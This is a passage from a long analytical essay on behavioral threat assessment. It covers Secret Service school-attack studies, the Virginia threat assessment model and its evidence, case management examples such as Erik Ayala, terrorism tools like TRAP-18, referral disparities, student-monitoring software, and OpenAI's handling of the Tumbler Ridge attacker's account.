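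| Labels harm harmless students. | No. Schools can limit the harm by flagging fewer students and responding more mildly. |

The six authors, four of whom worked for the Secret Service, held their own method to a lower standard than structured judgment. They recommended threat assessment as "suitable for use right now" while conceding that it, too, lacked comprehensive research on school attacks. Under the standard they applied to structured judgment, schools should have waited for that research.

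A school has to respond when a student asks his friends for a gun, and finding out why he asked requires much less statistical knowledge than giving him a risk score. This is a reasonable argument for investigating the request, but it does not establish that investigators will weigh the answers correctly.

### The Safe School Initiative

The Secret Service and the Department of Education were already collecting some of the missing evidence in a joint study, the Safe School Initiative, which began in 1999. *Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil, Reddy and Fein, 2000) reported the first results, and the final report followed in May 2002. The researchers looked for shootings by current or recent students who had deliberately chosen their school as the place to attack. They left out gang and drug violence, and personal disputes that happened to take place at school.

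The researchers found 37 incidents involving 41 attackers, the earliest in 1974. At least two researchers studied each case. They read police, school, court and mental health records, separately answered several hundred questions about it, and then agreed on a single set of answers. The team also interviewed 10 of the attackers. The records and interviews gave them much firmer evidence than press reports, which they had often found incomplete or wrong.

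The earliest attacker fit the later stereotypes poorly. NIJ Journal's *Preventing School Shootings* (2002) describes him as an 18-year-old honor student who brought guns and a homemade bomb to school, set off the fire alarm and shot at the janitors and firefighters who responded.

The attackers varied widely. They were between 11 and 21 years old, and nearly a quarter of them were not white. Some lived in stable families and others in foster homes. Their grades ranged from excellent to failing. Some were popular, some had no friends, and some had never been in trouble at school. Few had been diagnosed with a mental disorder before the attack.

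Vossekuil and colleagues concluded that there was no "accurate or useful" profile of the school shooter. All 41 attackers were male, however, so the researchers went too far in claiming that shared characteristics do nothing to advance an assessment of risk. Still, knowing that a student is male is of little practical use, because half of all students are.

Vossekuil and colleagues found that few attackers had shown any marked change in their grades, friendships, interest in school or disciplinary record. This finding contradicts O'Toole's list, which includes a dramatic change of behavior, such as falling grades or disregard for school rules.

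More than two-thirds of the attackers felt that others had bullied, threatened or injured them. According to NIJ Journal, more than three-quarters had threatened suicide, made suicidal gestures or tried to kill themselves. Both findings are good reasons to help unhappy students. But the study, like the Secret Service's work on assassins, had no comparison group, so it did not show that either was a risk factor for school attacks.

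### Plans, worried adults and classmates who knew

The attackers were more alike in what they did beforehand. Almost all had the idea before anything that happened that day could have provoked them, and more than three-quarters made a plan. But they often did so only shortly before the attack. Just over half had the idea at least two weeks ahead, and a similar share had a plan at least two days ahead. Assassins had usually taken weeks, months or years. A school therefore has less time to investigate than the Secret Service often does.

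In almost every incident the attacker had done something that worried other people, and in more than three-quarters an adult had expressed concern. One student wrote poems for his English class that presented homicide and suicide as answers to hopelessness. School officials decided that he had a family problem and did not intervene, and he later killed two people at the school. O'Toole observed that many harmless adolescents are fascinated by violence and death, although in hindsight the poems seem an obvious warning.

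The best-known finding is that in 81 percent of the incidents (30 of 37), at least one other person knew the attacker was considering or planning an attack. That person was almost always a friend, classmate or sibling. Attackers threatened their target beforehand in fewer than a quarter of the incidents, so a school that waited for such a threat would have missed most attackers. O'Toole's procedure might still have caught them, because she defined a threat as any expression of intent to do harm, including a remark to a friend.

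One boy at first planned only to bring a gun to school and look tough, so that the students who harassed him would leave him alone. Two friends persuaded him that he had to shoot someone. He asked others to wait on a mezzanine above the lobby, and they told so many people that 24 students, one with a camera, were watching from there when he opened fire and killed two people. His friends had changed his plan over a few days, and no one could have learned that from a list of his personality traits.

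The 81 percent figure is the share of attacks that other people knew about, not the chance that a student who talks about an attack will carry one out. That chance depends on how many students say such things without meaning them, which may be a large number. O'Toole notes anecdotal evidence that threats increase across the country after a widely reported shooting. If 30 attackers and 30,000 harmless students had talked about attacking a school, about one in 1,000 of those who talked would have been dangerous. These numbers are hypothetical, but they are consistent with the study.

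Vossekuil and colleagues also reported that a classmate or sibling who knew of the plan told an adult in only two cases. They sensibly advised schools to make it easier for students to come forward. But the study included only attacks that took place. It left out plots that police stopped because a student spoke up, as the girl in New Bedford did, so it cannot show how often students stay silent.

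### Later studies of attacks and averted plots

The FBI kept to its position, and in 2006 O'Toole was still telling the public that there was "no typical school shooter". The Secret Service repeated its research with newer cases. *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) examined 41 attacks from 2008 to 2017 and again found no profile of the attacker. All the attackers studied in depth had behaved in concerning ways beforehand, and most had communicated an intention to attack.

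Girls carried out about one in six of the newer attacks, so attackers no longer shared even the one trait common to all the earlier ones, being male. Most of the newer attackers had a history of school discipline and had shown psychological, behavioral or developmental symptoms, whereas the earlier study had found mixed disciplinary records and few diagnoses. The findings may differ partly because symptoms are easier to find than diagnoses, and because the 2019 study included knife attacks.

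The Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) examined 67 plots between 2006 and 2018 that somebody stopped before anyone was hurt, cases of a kind that the original study had left out. Friends, classmates and other peers most often saw or heard what the plotters said about their plans, and in these cases somebody acted on the information. The findings support the advice to make reporting easier.

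## 1998 to 2026: from predicting attacks to managing cases

The last chapter of the guide that Fein and Vossekuil wrote for police in 1998 covers case management, the continuing steps investigators take to lower the risk in a particular case once they decide that someone may be preparing an attack. These steps can include monitoring the person, offering support, limiting access to a weapon or a victim, protecting the target and reviewing the case. In *Threat assessment as a school violence prevention strategy* (2020), the psychologist Dewey Cornell calls the move from accurate prediction to this broader kind of prevention a fundamental shift in the field. The shift gave assessors a more manageable task, although its results are harder to measure.

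### How much evidence a response needs

J. Reid Meloy told Mother Jones that preventing attacks is like preventing heart disease. Doctors can't tell which patients will have a heart attack, but they can lower the risk for many of them.

How sure the assessor must be depends on the response. A response does more good than harm if:

**chance of an attack × share of attacks the response prevents × harm of an attack > harm of the response**

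Suppose a school judges that an attack would do 100,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary counseling referral, and that expelling a harmless student would do 100 times as much harm as that referral. Suppose also that either response would prevent half of the attacks. Counseling is then worthwhile for any student with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of attacking, but expulsion is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 500. A student with a 1 in 5,000 chance should get counseling and stay in school.

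The figures are invented, and no school could measure these quantities, but the example shows why a school can offer help on evidence far too weak to justify a severe punishment. Punishment may also fail to prevent an attack. In Education Next's *Predicting the Next School Shooting May Never Be Possible*, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie notes that an expulsion seems to have been one of the main triggers for the 1998 shooting at Thurston High School in Oregon. If expelling a student makes an attack more likely, then the more dangerous he seems, the more reason the school has not to expel him, or at least to keep watching him if it does.

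### Case management in the 1998 guide

Most investigations end without management because the investigator concludes that the subject poses no risk to a public figure. Fein and Vossekuil would close such a case unless the subject had broken the law or seemed likely to harm somebody else. Management begins if the facts suggest that the subject is interested in attacking a public figure, has a reason to do it and could try.

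Part of the work is protecting the target. The investigator tells the target's guards how to identify the subject, where he is and what he has been doing. Fein and Vossekuil want the guards to share information too, since they may, for example, have seen him at an event last month.

The other part is monitoring, controlling and redirecting the subject. The investigator usually tells him about the investigation and says plainly that his behavior has to change. Fein and Vossekuil allow exceptions, such as some cases involving militant groups. Their central premise is that an attack would be in nobody's interest, including the subject's, and they think hearing this consistently can help him give up the idea.

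A subject may cooperate with monitoring. An agency might ask him to check in regularly and report any travel plans, and many subjects agree because they want attention. To redirect him, the investigator looks for people or institutions that already have some influence over him or could help him, such as relatives, a probation officer, a clinic or a church. If the subject is mentally ill, it may be enough to keep reminding him that he must stay in treatment.

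The investigator also needs a detailed record of the subject's original behavior to tell whether he is changing, and then collects new information at intervals from several people who see him often. Fein and Vossekuil describe a prisoner who says he has lost interest in the governor, while the officer in charge of his cell block reports that he watches intently whenever the governor is on the news. A doctor who hardly knows the prisoner would be less useful than that officer.

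To close a case, the investigator must be able to explain why the subject once seemed to pose a threat and why that person is unlikely to pose one in the future, and document the changes that removed the concern. Fein and Vossekuil recommend ending contact gradually, because some subjects come to rely on it.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Ray Dolan, the invented mechanic, was doing better in June largely because he had a new job and was in treatment, and he could lose either after the investigator closed the file.

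### Erik Ayala, 2000 to 2009

A real case in Oregon raised the same problem. Mother Jones reports that in September 2000 a police officer at McNary High School in Keizer heard that a 16-year-old student, Erik Ayala, was angry at "preps" and planned to bring a gun to school. Ayala told the officer that he was unhappy but did not intend to hurt anyone. Two months later he took an overdose of painkillers.

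The Salem-Keizer school district set up a threat assessment program after Columbine. Before Ayala left the hospital, the program's team interviewed his friends, family and teachers. They learned that he had repeatedly talked about killing preps, had tried to buy a gun online and had written a hit list that included a close friend and a girl he liked.

After establishing that Ayala had no weapons, the team arranged counseling, tutoring at home and help with his interests in music and computers. School police officers chatted with him and his friends to see how he was doing. A teacher he admired checked in with him and passed on information to the team. Over the next year and a half, his outlook improved and the warning signs faded.

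When Ayala graduated in 2002, the school team handed his case to a local team for adults, which included police officers and county health staff. He lived with his parents, found a computer job at an electronics store and continued counseling. Together, the two teams watched over him for nearly five years.

In 2006 he moved to Portland, 60 miles away, where he knew hardly anyone. He struggled to keep a job, became more and more withdrawn, and was no longer in touch with either team. In January 2009 he bought a pistol at a pawnshop. Two weeks later he shot nine people, most of them teenagers, outside an all-ages dance club, killing two girls before he killed himself.

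John Van Dreal, a psychologist who worked on the case, believes the teams interrupted Ayala's planning when he was in high school, though nobody can know whether he would have attacked the school without their help. What happened later fits the idea that risk depends on circumstances. In 2002 Ayala had regular contact with his family, friends and a counselor, but by 2009 he had been out of work for months, rarely spoke to his friends and owned a gun.

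His circumstances do not fully explain the attack, however. Van Dreal points out that Ayala attacked much the same kind of people he had talked about killing almost a decade earlier. His resentment had apparently lasted through the years when he seemed to be doing well. An assessor who judged him safe in 2002 might have been right about that year, but that judgment would have depended on support he later lost. The Secret Service's tenth question, about what could make an attack more likely, might have led the assessor to plan for a move to another city, although someone there would still have had to take over his case.

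An institution can also lose its influence over a person by removing them. Pima Community College in Arizona forced out Jared Loughner after its threat assessment team looked into his disruptive behavior, and in 2011 he shot Representative Gabrielle Giffords and 18 other people.

Sometimes the follow-up fails while the student is still in school. In 2013 a student at Arapahoe High School in Colorado killed another student and himself after the school's team had rated him a low-level risk. Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, a review for the research organization CNA, reports that the team had not considered all the available information and that its safety plan lacked enough follow-up. Sarah Goodrum, a researcher who studied the shooting, explains in the National Academies' workshop record, *K-12 Behavioral Threat Assessment Efficacy and Implementation Evaluation Research* (2024), that teams are not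 always clear about what case management should look like after an assessment.

### The Virginia model

Threats in schools are far more common than the Secret Service researchers' studies of attacks might suggest. *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) cites a national estimate of about 480,000 threats of physical attack in public schools in one year, about 20,000 of them involving a weapon. Many schools responded with "zero tolerance", which typically meant removing the student at once, however minor the threat.

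Cornell and his colleagues at the University of Virginia developed an alternative in 2001. They first called it the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines and later renamed it the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines, according to Cornell's *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (2019). A school's team usually has an administrator, a police officer assigned to the school and at least one mental health professional. An administrator can resolve a simple case alone.

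The team interviews the student, the target and any witnesses, then decides whether the threat is transient or substantive. A student who says "I'm going to kill you" may be joking, speaking in anger or threatening a fistfight, and in rare cases means it literally. A transient threat poses no serious danger, and the team resolves it without elaborate precautions. If the threat is substantive, meaning credible, the team warns and protects the target, tries to settle the underlying conflict and considers discipline. For a very serious threat, such as a specific plan to shoot someone, it also brings in the police or mental health services, writes a safety plan and keeps monitoring the student.

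The distinction is useful but not very precise. The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* reports that raters agreed on how to classify 70 percent of 148 written cases. The kappa statistic was 0.53, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In the full sample of 844 cases, students attempted to carry out only 2.5 percent of threats, but they were 36 times more likely to attempt to carry out a substantive threat than any other kind. Larger studies have found more violence and a smaller difference between substantive and other threats. Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2025) counted 1,533 attacks after 14,126 assessments in Florida, or 10.9 percent, in *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*. Only 38 of the cases involved a serious injury.

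Most of these attacks are very different from a school shooting. Daviess reports that in another study, of 166 schools in five states, students carried out 177 attacks, of which 7 caused serious injuries, 68 minor ones and 102 none. Across the two large studies, students attempted violence in about 30 percent of very serious cases, 22 to 33 percent of serious cases and 7 or 8 percent of transient cases.

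Daviess concludes, probably too favorably, that teams had correctly identified most of the students who later attempted violence as posing substantive threats. Cornell told the National Academies workshop that schools in Florida easily resolved about 80 percent of threats. If 800 of 1,000 cases are transient and 7 or 8 percent of those students attempt violence, the transient cases produce about 60 attempts. The other 200 cases produce between 44 and 66. Students judged to pose substantive threats are therefore more likely to attempt violence, but roughly half of the attempts would still come from students the team did not consider a serious danger, because there are so many more of them. Daviess sensibly advises teams to reassess transient cases when new information arrives.

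### The randomized trial of 2012

Cornell and two colleagues tested the model in a school district that agreed to assign its 40 schools at random. Staff at 20 schools received the training immediately, while the other 20 waited a year as the comparison group. During that year, officials identified 201 students who had made threats, 100 in the program schools and 101 in the comparison schools. Cornell told the University of Virginia that, to his knowledge, the study was the first randomized trial of any kind of threat assessment.

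Cornell and Lovegrove give the results:

| Response to students who made threats | Program schools | Comparison schools | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | 56% | 25% | 3.98 |
| Parent conference | 75% | 55% | 2.57 |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% | 0.35 |
| Transfer to an alternative school | 4% | 20% | 0.13 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of each response in the two groups, adjusted for the students' sex, race and school level and the severity of the threat. It can make a difference look larger than the percentages do. Cornell and Lovegrove write that students in program schools were about one-third as likely to receive a long-term suspension, but that is a ratio of odds. Going by the percentages, they were about half as likely, which is still a large effect.

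The program clearly changed how schools treated these students. Schools that followed it more closely also used counseling more and long suspensions less.

The trial did not establish whether the program reduced violence. Only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, so the researchers did not compare the groups. Even a split of five in comparison schools and two in program schools would have been weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time.

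### Studies without random assignment

The earliest field tests had no comparison schools. Teams in 35 Virginia schools handled 188 threats, and principals interviewed later reported no case in which a student had carried one out. A team in Memphis had similar results with 209 cases that were more serious. These studies showed that schools could use the method without an obvious disaster, but not that the students would have been violent without it.

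Later studies compared schools that had chosen the Virginia model with schools that had not. In *A Retrospective Study of School Safety Conditions in High Schools*, Cornell, Sheras and colleagues examined 95 high schools using the model, 131 using local procedures and 54 with no threat assessment. Students at schools using the model reported less bullying and more willingness to seek help. Those schools averaged 10 long-term suspensions and the others 15, a modest difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

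In a 2011 study of 23 high schools, the rate of long-term suspensions fell from 8.2 to 3.9 per 1,000 students after the schools adopted the model, while the rate in 26 comparison schools stayed at 10.9. Recorded bullying fell from 5.3 to 1.1 incidents per 1,000 students. The bullying result is less convincing because the schools that adopted the model started well above the comparison schools' rate of 1.2, and a school often improves after an unusually bad year whatever it does.

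The differences were smaller across the whole state. Cornell and Lovegrove compared 971 Virginia schools that used the model with 824 that did not. The schools that used it had 19 percent fewer long-term suspensions and 8 percent fewer short-term ones. These figures cover all suspensions, including many that had nothing to do with threats, so one would expect a weaker effect than in the trial.

Outcomes may also depend on which method of threat assessment a school uses. Maeng, Cornell and Huang (2020), in *Student threat assessment as an alternative to exclusionary discipline*, studied 657 students in schools using Cornell's model and 661 in schools using a more general form of threat assessment. Students in the schools using Cornell's model had 41 percent lower odds of suspension and 53 percent lower odds of police or court action.

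Evidence from outside Cornell's group is less encouraging. Daviess cites a 2025 doctoral dissertation by Sheila Stein, who surveyed 121 California high schools and found that greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspension rates.

*An Evaluation of a Statewide Approach to the Prevention and Intervention* (2024), by the research organization WestEd and the Texas School Safety Center, evaluated Texas's threat assessment training. The center helps the state set its rules on threat assessment, so the evaluation was not fully independent. The researchers compared schools that said they followed the training closely with similar schools that said they did not. This comparison can test whether following the training more closely helps, but not whether having a team is better than having none, because Texas requires a team for every campus.

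The Texas researchers found that practice varied widely between schools. Many schools lacked good systems for tracking cases, or lacked services to which they could refer students. *Implementing Behavioral Threat Assessment Programs to Improve School Safety*, by Baskerville and Stern, describes a follow-up survey in which 46 percent of respondents named limited staff time as their main difficulty. A team short of time will find it hard to monitor a student for months.

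### Counting attacks that never happened

Ritchie argues in Education Next that fewer suspensions mainly confirm that schools are following the program, because suspending fewer students is part of it. A school could halve its suspensions without becoming safer. Keeping students in school is still worthwhile, since suspended students are more likely to fall behind and drop out.

A direct test would need tens of thousands of schools. Ritchie cites 145 incidents in 2020–21 in which someone fired or brandished a gun on school property, among more than 130,000 schools, or about one for every 900 schools. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 45,000 schools in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a program that halved such incidents, compared with 20 in each group in the 2012 trial. Planned attacks by students are much rarer, so a trial that counted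 only planned attacks would have to be even larger.

Meloy's comparison with heart disease fails here because attacks are far too rare for threat assessors to tell whether they are preventing them by counting how many occur. Doctors cannot say which patient a drug has saved, but they can give it to thousands of people and count the heart attacks.

Threat assessment practitioners can point to individual cases. Jeff Dunn, a Los Angeles police sergeant, told Mother Jones about a firefighting recruit who said he would come back and massacre everyone if the academy dismissed him. Police searched his home and found nearly a dozen semiautomatic handguns and assault rifles and a homemade explosive device. Dunn has no doubt that the man would have attacked. The evidence is strong, but even in this case nobody can be certain.

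Totals of prevented attacks are less convincing. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that an FBI unit had helped prevent almost 150 attacks in a year, but most of the experts whom Mother Jones interviewed avoided such definite claims. The unit's leader said that only one of its hundreds of subjects had gone on to injure anyone, but that record doesn't show how many would have attacked without the unit's help. If 40 of 400 subjects would have, the unit prevented a great deal of violence, but if only one would have, it could have achieved the same record by doing nothing.

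If a team correctly recognizes that a student is preparing an attack and persuades him to stop, researchers who later check for violence will count him as harmless, and the team's accurate warning will look like a mistake. The Florida attack rates describe what happened after schools intervened, so they may understate how dangerous some students were at the start.

Researchers sometimes ask team members about their own work. In *School team fidelity in behavioral threat assessment*, Cornell, Konold and colleagues (2026) surveyed 584 team members in 314 schools. Members of teams that followed the model more closely were more likely to believe they could prevent violence. They may be right, but people who have worked hard on a case have an obvious reason to think their work helped.

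Cornell has also helped evaluate the model he developed, which he discloses in his papers. His group dominates research on threat assessment, though Ritchie somewhat overstates this in writing that essentially all of it is Cornell's. According to the National Academies, the research organization RTI International reviewed 32 studies of threat assessment in schools and found that more than half evaluated his model or its predecessor. More than half took place in Virginia, and half collected data at only one point in time, without a comparison group. Disclosure does not remove the possible bias, and trials by other researchers would be the best remedy.

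Cornell acknowledged at the workshop that research cannot prove his model prevents school shootings, because they are so rare that a study would need a very large sample. He had also declined to credit the model for a long period without school shootings in Virginia, since that period began in 1998 and the model dates from 2001. He defends the model because schools need some way to respond to threats, and teams have resolved thousands of them with no deaths and very few serious injuries while keeping most students in school. These are good reasons to prefer threat assessment to automatic suspension, but they don't show how many attacks the teams have prevented.

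### Teams in almost every school

American schools adopted threat assessment before better evidence was available. Virginia required threat assessment teams at its public colleges after a student killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. In 2013 it became the first state to require them in public schools, according to Youth Today. Florida required threat assessment in 2018 after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, according to The Trace, and Texas passed its own law a year later.

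Federal agencies encouraged the change with guidance and money. In 2002, Fein and colleagues wrote a school guide that adapted the Secret Service's method for educators, and the agency published a new guide in 2018. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 included $200 million to continue an earlier federal program that supported threat assessment and training. In August 2025, the American National Standards Institute approved a school security standard that covers threat assessment (Cornell, 2025, *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment*).

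A Secret Service official told the National Academies workshop that, by September 2024, 39 states required or strongly encouraged schools to use threat assessment. The Secret Service and a research center run by RAND then surveyed 1,746 principals about the 2024–25 school year. Campus Safety's *97% of Schools Have Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management Teams* (2026) reports that nearly every public school or its district had a team or an equivalent. Johnson's *Most schools using behavioral threat assessment* adds that the same researchers found wide variation in how schools used threat assessment.

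As the practice spread, teams took on much more than planned attacks. The Texas Education Code's *Threat Assessment and Safe and Supportive School Program and Team* includes bullying, fighting, dating violence and threats of self-harm in its definition of harmful behavior. Many of the students involved need help, but with such a broad definition, a large number of resolved cases may provide little evidence about targeted violence.

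Some states do not even collect case counts. New Jersey required schools to have teams by September 2023, but a year later Chalkbeat's *New Jersey requires threat assessment teams* (2024) reported that the law did not require them to submit any data about their work.

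## 2001 to 2026: where profiling survived and what critics say

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the U.S. government required men from 25 countries, almost all of them Muslim-majority, to register with the immigration authorities. More than 80,000 did so, and no terrorism conviction is known to have resulted. The program screened people by nationality, sex and age while the Secret Service and the Department of Education were telling schools not to rely on profiles.

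Profiles also survived in school gossip, monitoring software and political proposals. Critics of threat assessment argued that its lists of warning behaviors were a kind of profile.

### Terrorist profiles and pathways

Researchers had tried to profile terrorists long before 2001. In 1977 Charles Russell and Bowman Miller used published data on more than 350 members of 18 groups to describe the typical terrorist. He was an unmarried man of 22 to 25 from a prosperous family, who lived in a city, had some university education and held extreme political views. That description fits many harmless students and excludes many terrorists.

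The psychologist John Horgan wrote that attempts to profile terrorists had "failed resoundingly". In *From Profiles to Pathways and Roots to Routes*, Horgan (2008) thought a profile unlikely even for members of a single movement, though he did not claim it was impossible. One difficulty is that terrorist groups need people for very different jobs. *Beyond binary*, a study of roles in terrorism, cites research that found at least five roles in the Provisional Irish Republican Army, including gunman, bombmaker and gunrunner.

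Horgan proposed studying how people become involved in terrorism, what they do while they are involved and how they leave. He had noticed in interviews that former terrorists tended to repeat the group's propaganda about injustice when asked why they had joined, but when asked how they had joined, they talked more about what had attracted them, such as excitement or status. Some left when daily life in an illegal group turned out to be grim, so Horgan suggested that governments publicize this to possible recruits.

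This approach is much like the Secret Service's, which asked how assassins moved from an idea to an attack. It also has the same weakness if researchers study only people who became terrorists. *Clarifying the Explanatory Context for Developing Theories of Radicalization* lists the shift from profiles to processes as a point of growing agreement among researchers, but acknowledges that it is still hard to specify who will turn to political violence.

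Not everyone gave up on profiles. *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* accepts that members of terrorist groups have no common profile but suggests two for people who attack alone. One describes a loner with a grievance and experience with weapons, often with signs of a mental disorder. The other describes someone so affected by other people's suffering that they feel obliged to avenge it. These profiles may describe some attackers well, but they would work badly for finding new ones, because the second could also fit many people who pose no threat, such as aid workers.

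### What TRAP-18 and WAVR-21 contain

Threat assessors now often use structured lists to organize what they know about a person. J. Reid Meloy developed the best-known list for terrorism, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. It is a structured professional judgment tool with 18 indicators, eight of which are "proximal warning behaviors" that should appear relatively close to an attack.

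| Warning behavior | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause that damages the rest of the subject's life |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as the successor of earlier attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the planned attack, that may test the subject's ability to be violent |
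| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity connected with the target |
| Leakage | Telling someone other than the target about the intention to attack |
| Last resort | Believing that violence is necessary and that time is running out |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand |

The other ten indicators are "distal characteristics", which are usually present earlier. They include a personal grievance, an ideology, reliance on an online community, mental disorder, and a history of criminal violence.

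Meloy and the psychologist Stephen White had earlier created the Workplace Assessment of Violence Risk, or WAVR-21, for employers and colleges. Its 21 items include motives for violence, access to weapons, planning, job problems, suicidal thoughts and domestic violence. They also include influences that might steady the person, such as a supportive family. An assessor using it on Ray Dolan, the invented mechanic, would have covered much the same topics as the ten questions.

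### How researchers tested the instruments

Researchers have mostly tested TRAP-18 on known terrorists. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review, describes a study of 22 people who had committed terrorist acts, more than half of whom showed 13 of the 18 indicators. In three studies of single attackers, researchers found 12, 14 and 15 of the indicators. *Application of the TRAP-18 Framework* (Brugh, Desmarais and Simons-Rudolph, 2020) also examines lone terrorists, in the United States and Western Europe.

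Such studies show that the indicators describe attackers reasonably well. Without a comparison group, they cannot supply a false positive rate.

The order in which the indicators appear is somewhat better evidence. In Justice Trends' *Dr. Reid Meloy*, Meloy describes a study with colleagues at University College London that mapped the indicators over time in 125 lone terrorists. The warning behaviors appeared closer to the attack than the distal characteristics did. This supports using warning behaviors to judge urgency once a case is open, although the sample included only people who went on to commit or attempt terrorism.

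A few studies have compared violent people with nonviolent ones. *Beyond binary* summarizes one by Challacombe and Lucas on sovereign citizens, Americans who deny that the government has authority over them. Eight of the 18 indicators were associated with violent crime: four distal characteristics and four warning behaviors (pathway, identification, leakage and last resort). Novel aggression and energy burst were associated with less violence, the opposite of what an assessor would expect.

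*The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (2026), which Meloy co-wrote, gives a more favorable account of the research. It names energy burst as one of four warning behaviors that distinguish attackers from other people in several studies, including Challacombe and Lucas. If the summary in *Beyond binary* is right, energy burst did distinguish the two groups in that study, but in the wrong direction. On this evidence, an assessor should be wary of treating a sudden increase in activity as a sign of imminent danger.

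There is less evidence for WAVR-21. In 2013 Meloy, White and Stephen Hart published a test in which raters applied it to files from real workplace cases. They measured how well the raters agreed. Agreement is necessary for a useful instrument, but raters can agree and still be wrong. Neither instrument has an established error rate for the people police units or employers assess.

TRAP-18's publisher, MHS, explains in *TRAP-18* that the instrument has no norms and that assessors should not count indicators to determine a level of risk. The assessor makes the final judgment. This is sensible given the evidence, but it makes the instrument hard to test, because two assessors can find the same indicators and reach different conclusions without either misusing it.

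### Can conduct be a profile too?

A critic might say that a list of warning behaviors is just a profile of conduct, because researchers list what past attackers did and compare other people with it, much as earlier experts did with age and build.

In 2007 the Transportation Security Administration began deploying officers at airports across the United States to watch passengers for behavior that supposedly revealed fear, stress or deception. Officers added up points for these behaviors and took aside passengers who scored too high. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that about $900 million had been spent on the program without good evidence that it worked. The program had all the faults of a prospective profile even though it looked at behavior, because harmless travelers are often nervous and the officers were watching everyone.

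Four of TRAP-18's distal characteristics also have close counterparts in the national commission's 1969 description of the likely assassin. They are failure to form a lasting sexual relationship, thwarted career goals, an ideology and failure to join an extremist group.

Defenders reply that the warning behaviors differ in kind from the traits in a profile. Angela Guldimann and Meloy, in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (2020), describe them as patterns of change that may show the risk is accelerating. A person can stop following a politician but has no control over a trait such as age.

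This reply partly succeeds, but being recent and changeable is not enough, because a traveler's sweating is both. As in Dolan's case, conduct matters most when it connects the person with a target and would be hard to explain without a plan. Pathway behavior and leakage usually meet that standard. Fixation and identification often do not, since a man can be obsessed with a politician or admire violent revolutionaries without intending to hurt anyone.

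The reply fails for most of the distal characteristics. They may help an investigator understand a subject's motives or decide what support he needs, but they should not be the reason for suspecting him. In *Seeing through Troubled Water*, Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic (2025) propose focusing narrowly on behavioral warning signals to prevent terrorist violence, which would avoid much of this problem.

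How an assessor uses a list also matters. An employer who counted items on WAVR-21 would turn it into a loose profile, just as O'Toole's instructions turned her list for schools into one.

### Race, disability and referral

Even a sound procedure can treat groups unequally if teachers report some students more readily than others. Searchlight New Mexico, a nonprofit news organization, obtained figures for Albuquerque's public schools in the 2018–19 school year. Special education students were 18 percent of enrollment but 56 percent of those assessed as possible threats, and Black students were 2.6 percent of enrollment but 9.6 percent of those assessed. Special education students were therefore almost six times as likely to be assessed as other students, and Black students were about four times as likely as non-Black students.

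In a 2018 paper, Dewey Cornell and his colleagues examined what happened to 1,836 students in 779 Virginia schools after they received a threat assessment. Black, Hispanic and white students were about equally likely to be suspended, to be transferred or to face legal action. Having a weapon and making a threat that the team considered serious were the most consistent predictors of these outcomes.

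The two findings are compatible. Suppose that schools suspend a quarter of the students they assess, whatever their race, but assess Black students at four times the rate of others. Black students are then four times as likely as others to be assessed and then suspended, even though the teams treat all the students they assess alike.

The Albuquerque figures do not prove that teachers were biased. Some disabilities make outbursts more likely, and a school may use a threat assessment to get help for a student who has had an outburst. But a student whose disability leads him to say alarming things may be much less dangerous than his words suggest. That is a reason for the team to include someone who knows his disability, and for districts to publish how many students from each group they refer and what happens afterward.

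Informal profiles can influence who gets reported. In Psychiatric News' *Threat Assessment Can Help Prevent School Violence* (2023), the child psychiatrist Rebecca Klisz-Hulbert describes the myth of "the quiet one", the student in black whom classmates expect to be the next shooter. The label invites bullying and isolates the student further, so it may cause some of the misery that threat assessors try to relieve.

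### Software that watches students

Many American school districts use software such as Gaggle, which scans students' messages and documents for signs of violence or self-harm and alerts staff. The software screens students who have done nothing to attract attention, as a prospective profile would, but it shares threat assessment's focus on what students write rather than who they are.

The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. The remaining third is a respectable yield for finding students who need help, but very few of those students, if any, will have been planning an attack.

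The software also misses much of what people say aloud. Klisz-Hulbert notes that students mostly reveal violent intentions in personal conversations. She adds that in the Secret Service study of 67 averted school plots, 89 percent were discovered because the plotters had communicated their intent. A friend who hears such a remark knows whether the speaker was joking, but a program usually can't determine that from one sentence.

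A false alarm does little harm if a counselor talks privately with the student. But the same Associated Press report described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested and strip-searched after software flagged an offensive joke about killing. The girl had made the statement, but the adults did not ask what she meant by it.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

Companies that run chatbots also screen their users. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it sends conversations suggesting a plan to harm others to a small team of human reviewers. The team could refer a case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

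On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI then confirmed that its systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for content related to violence, and that it had banned the account. The company had considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the authorities.

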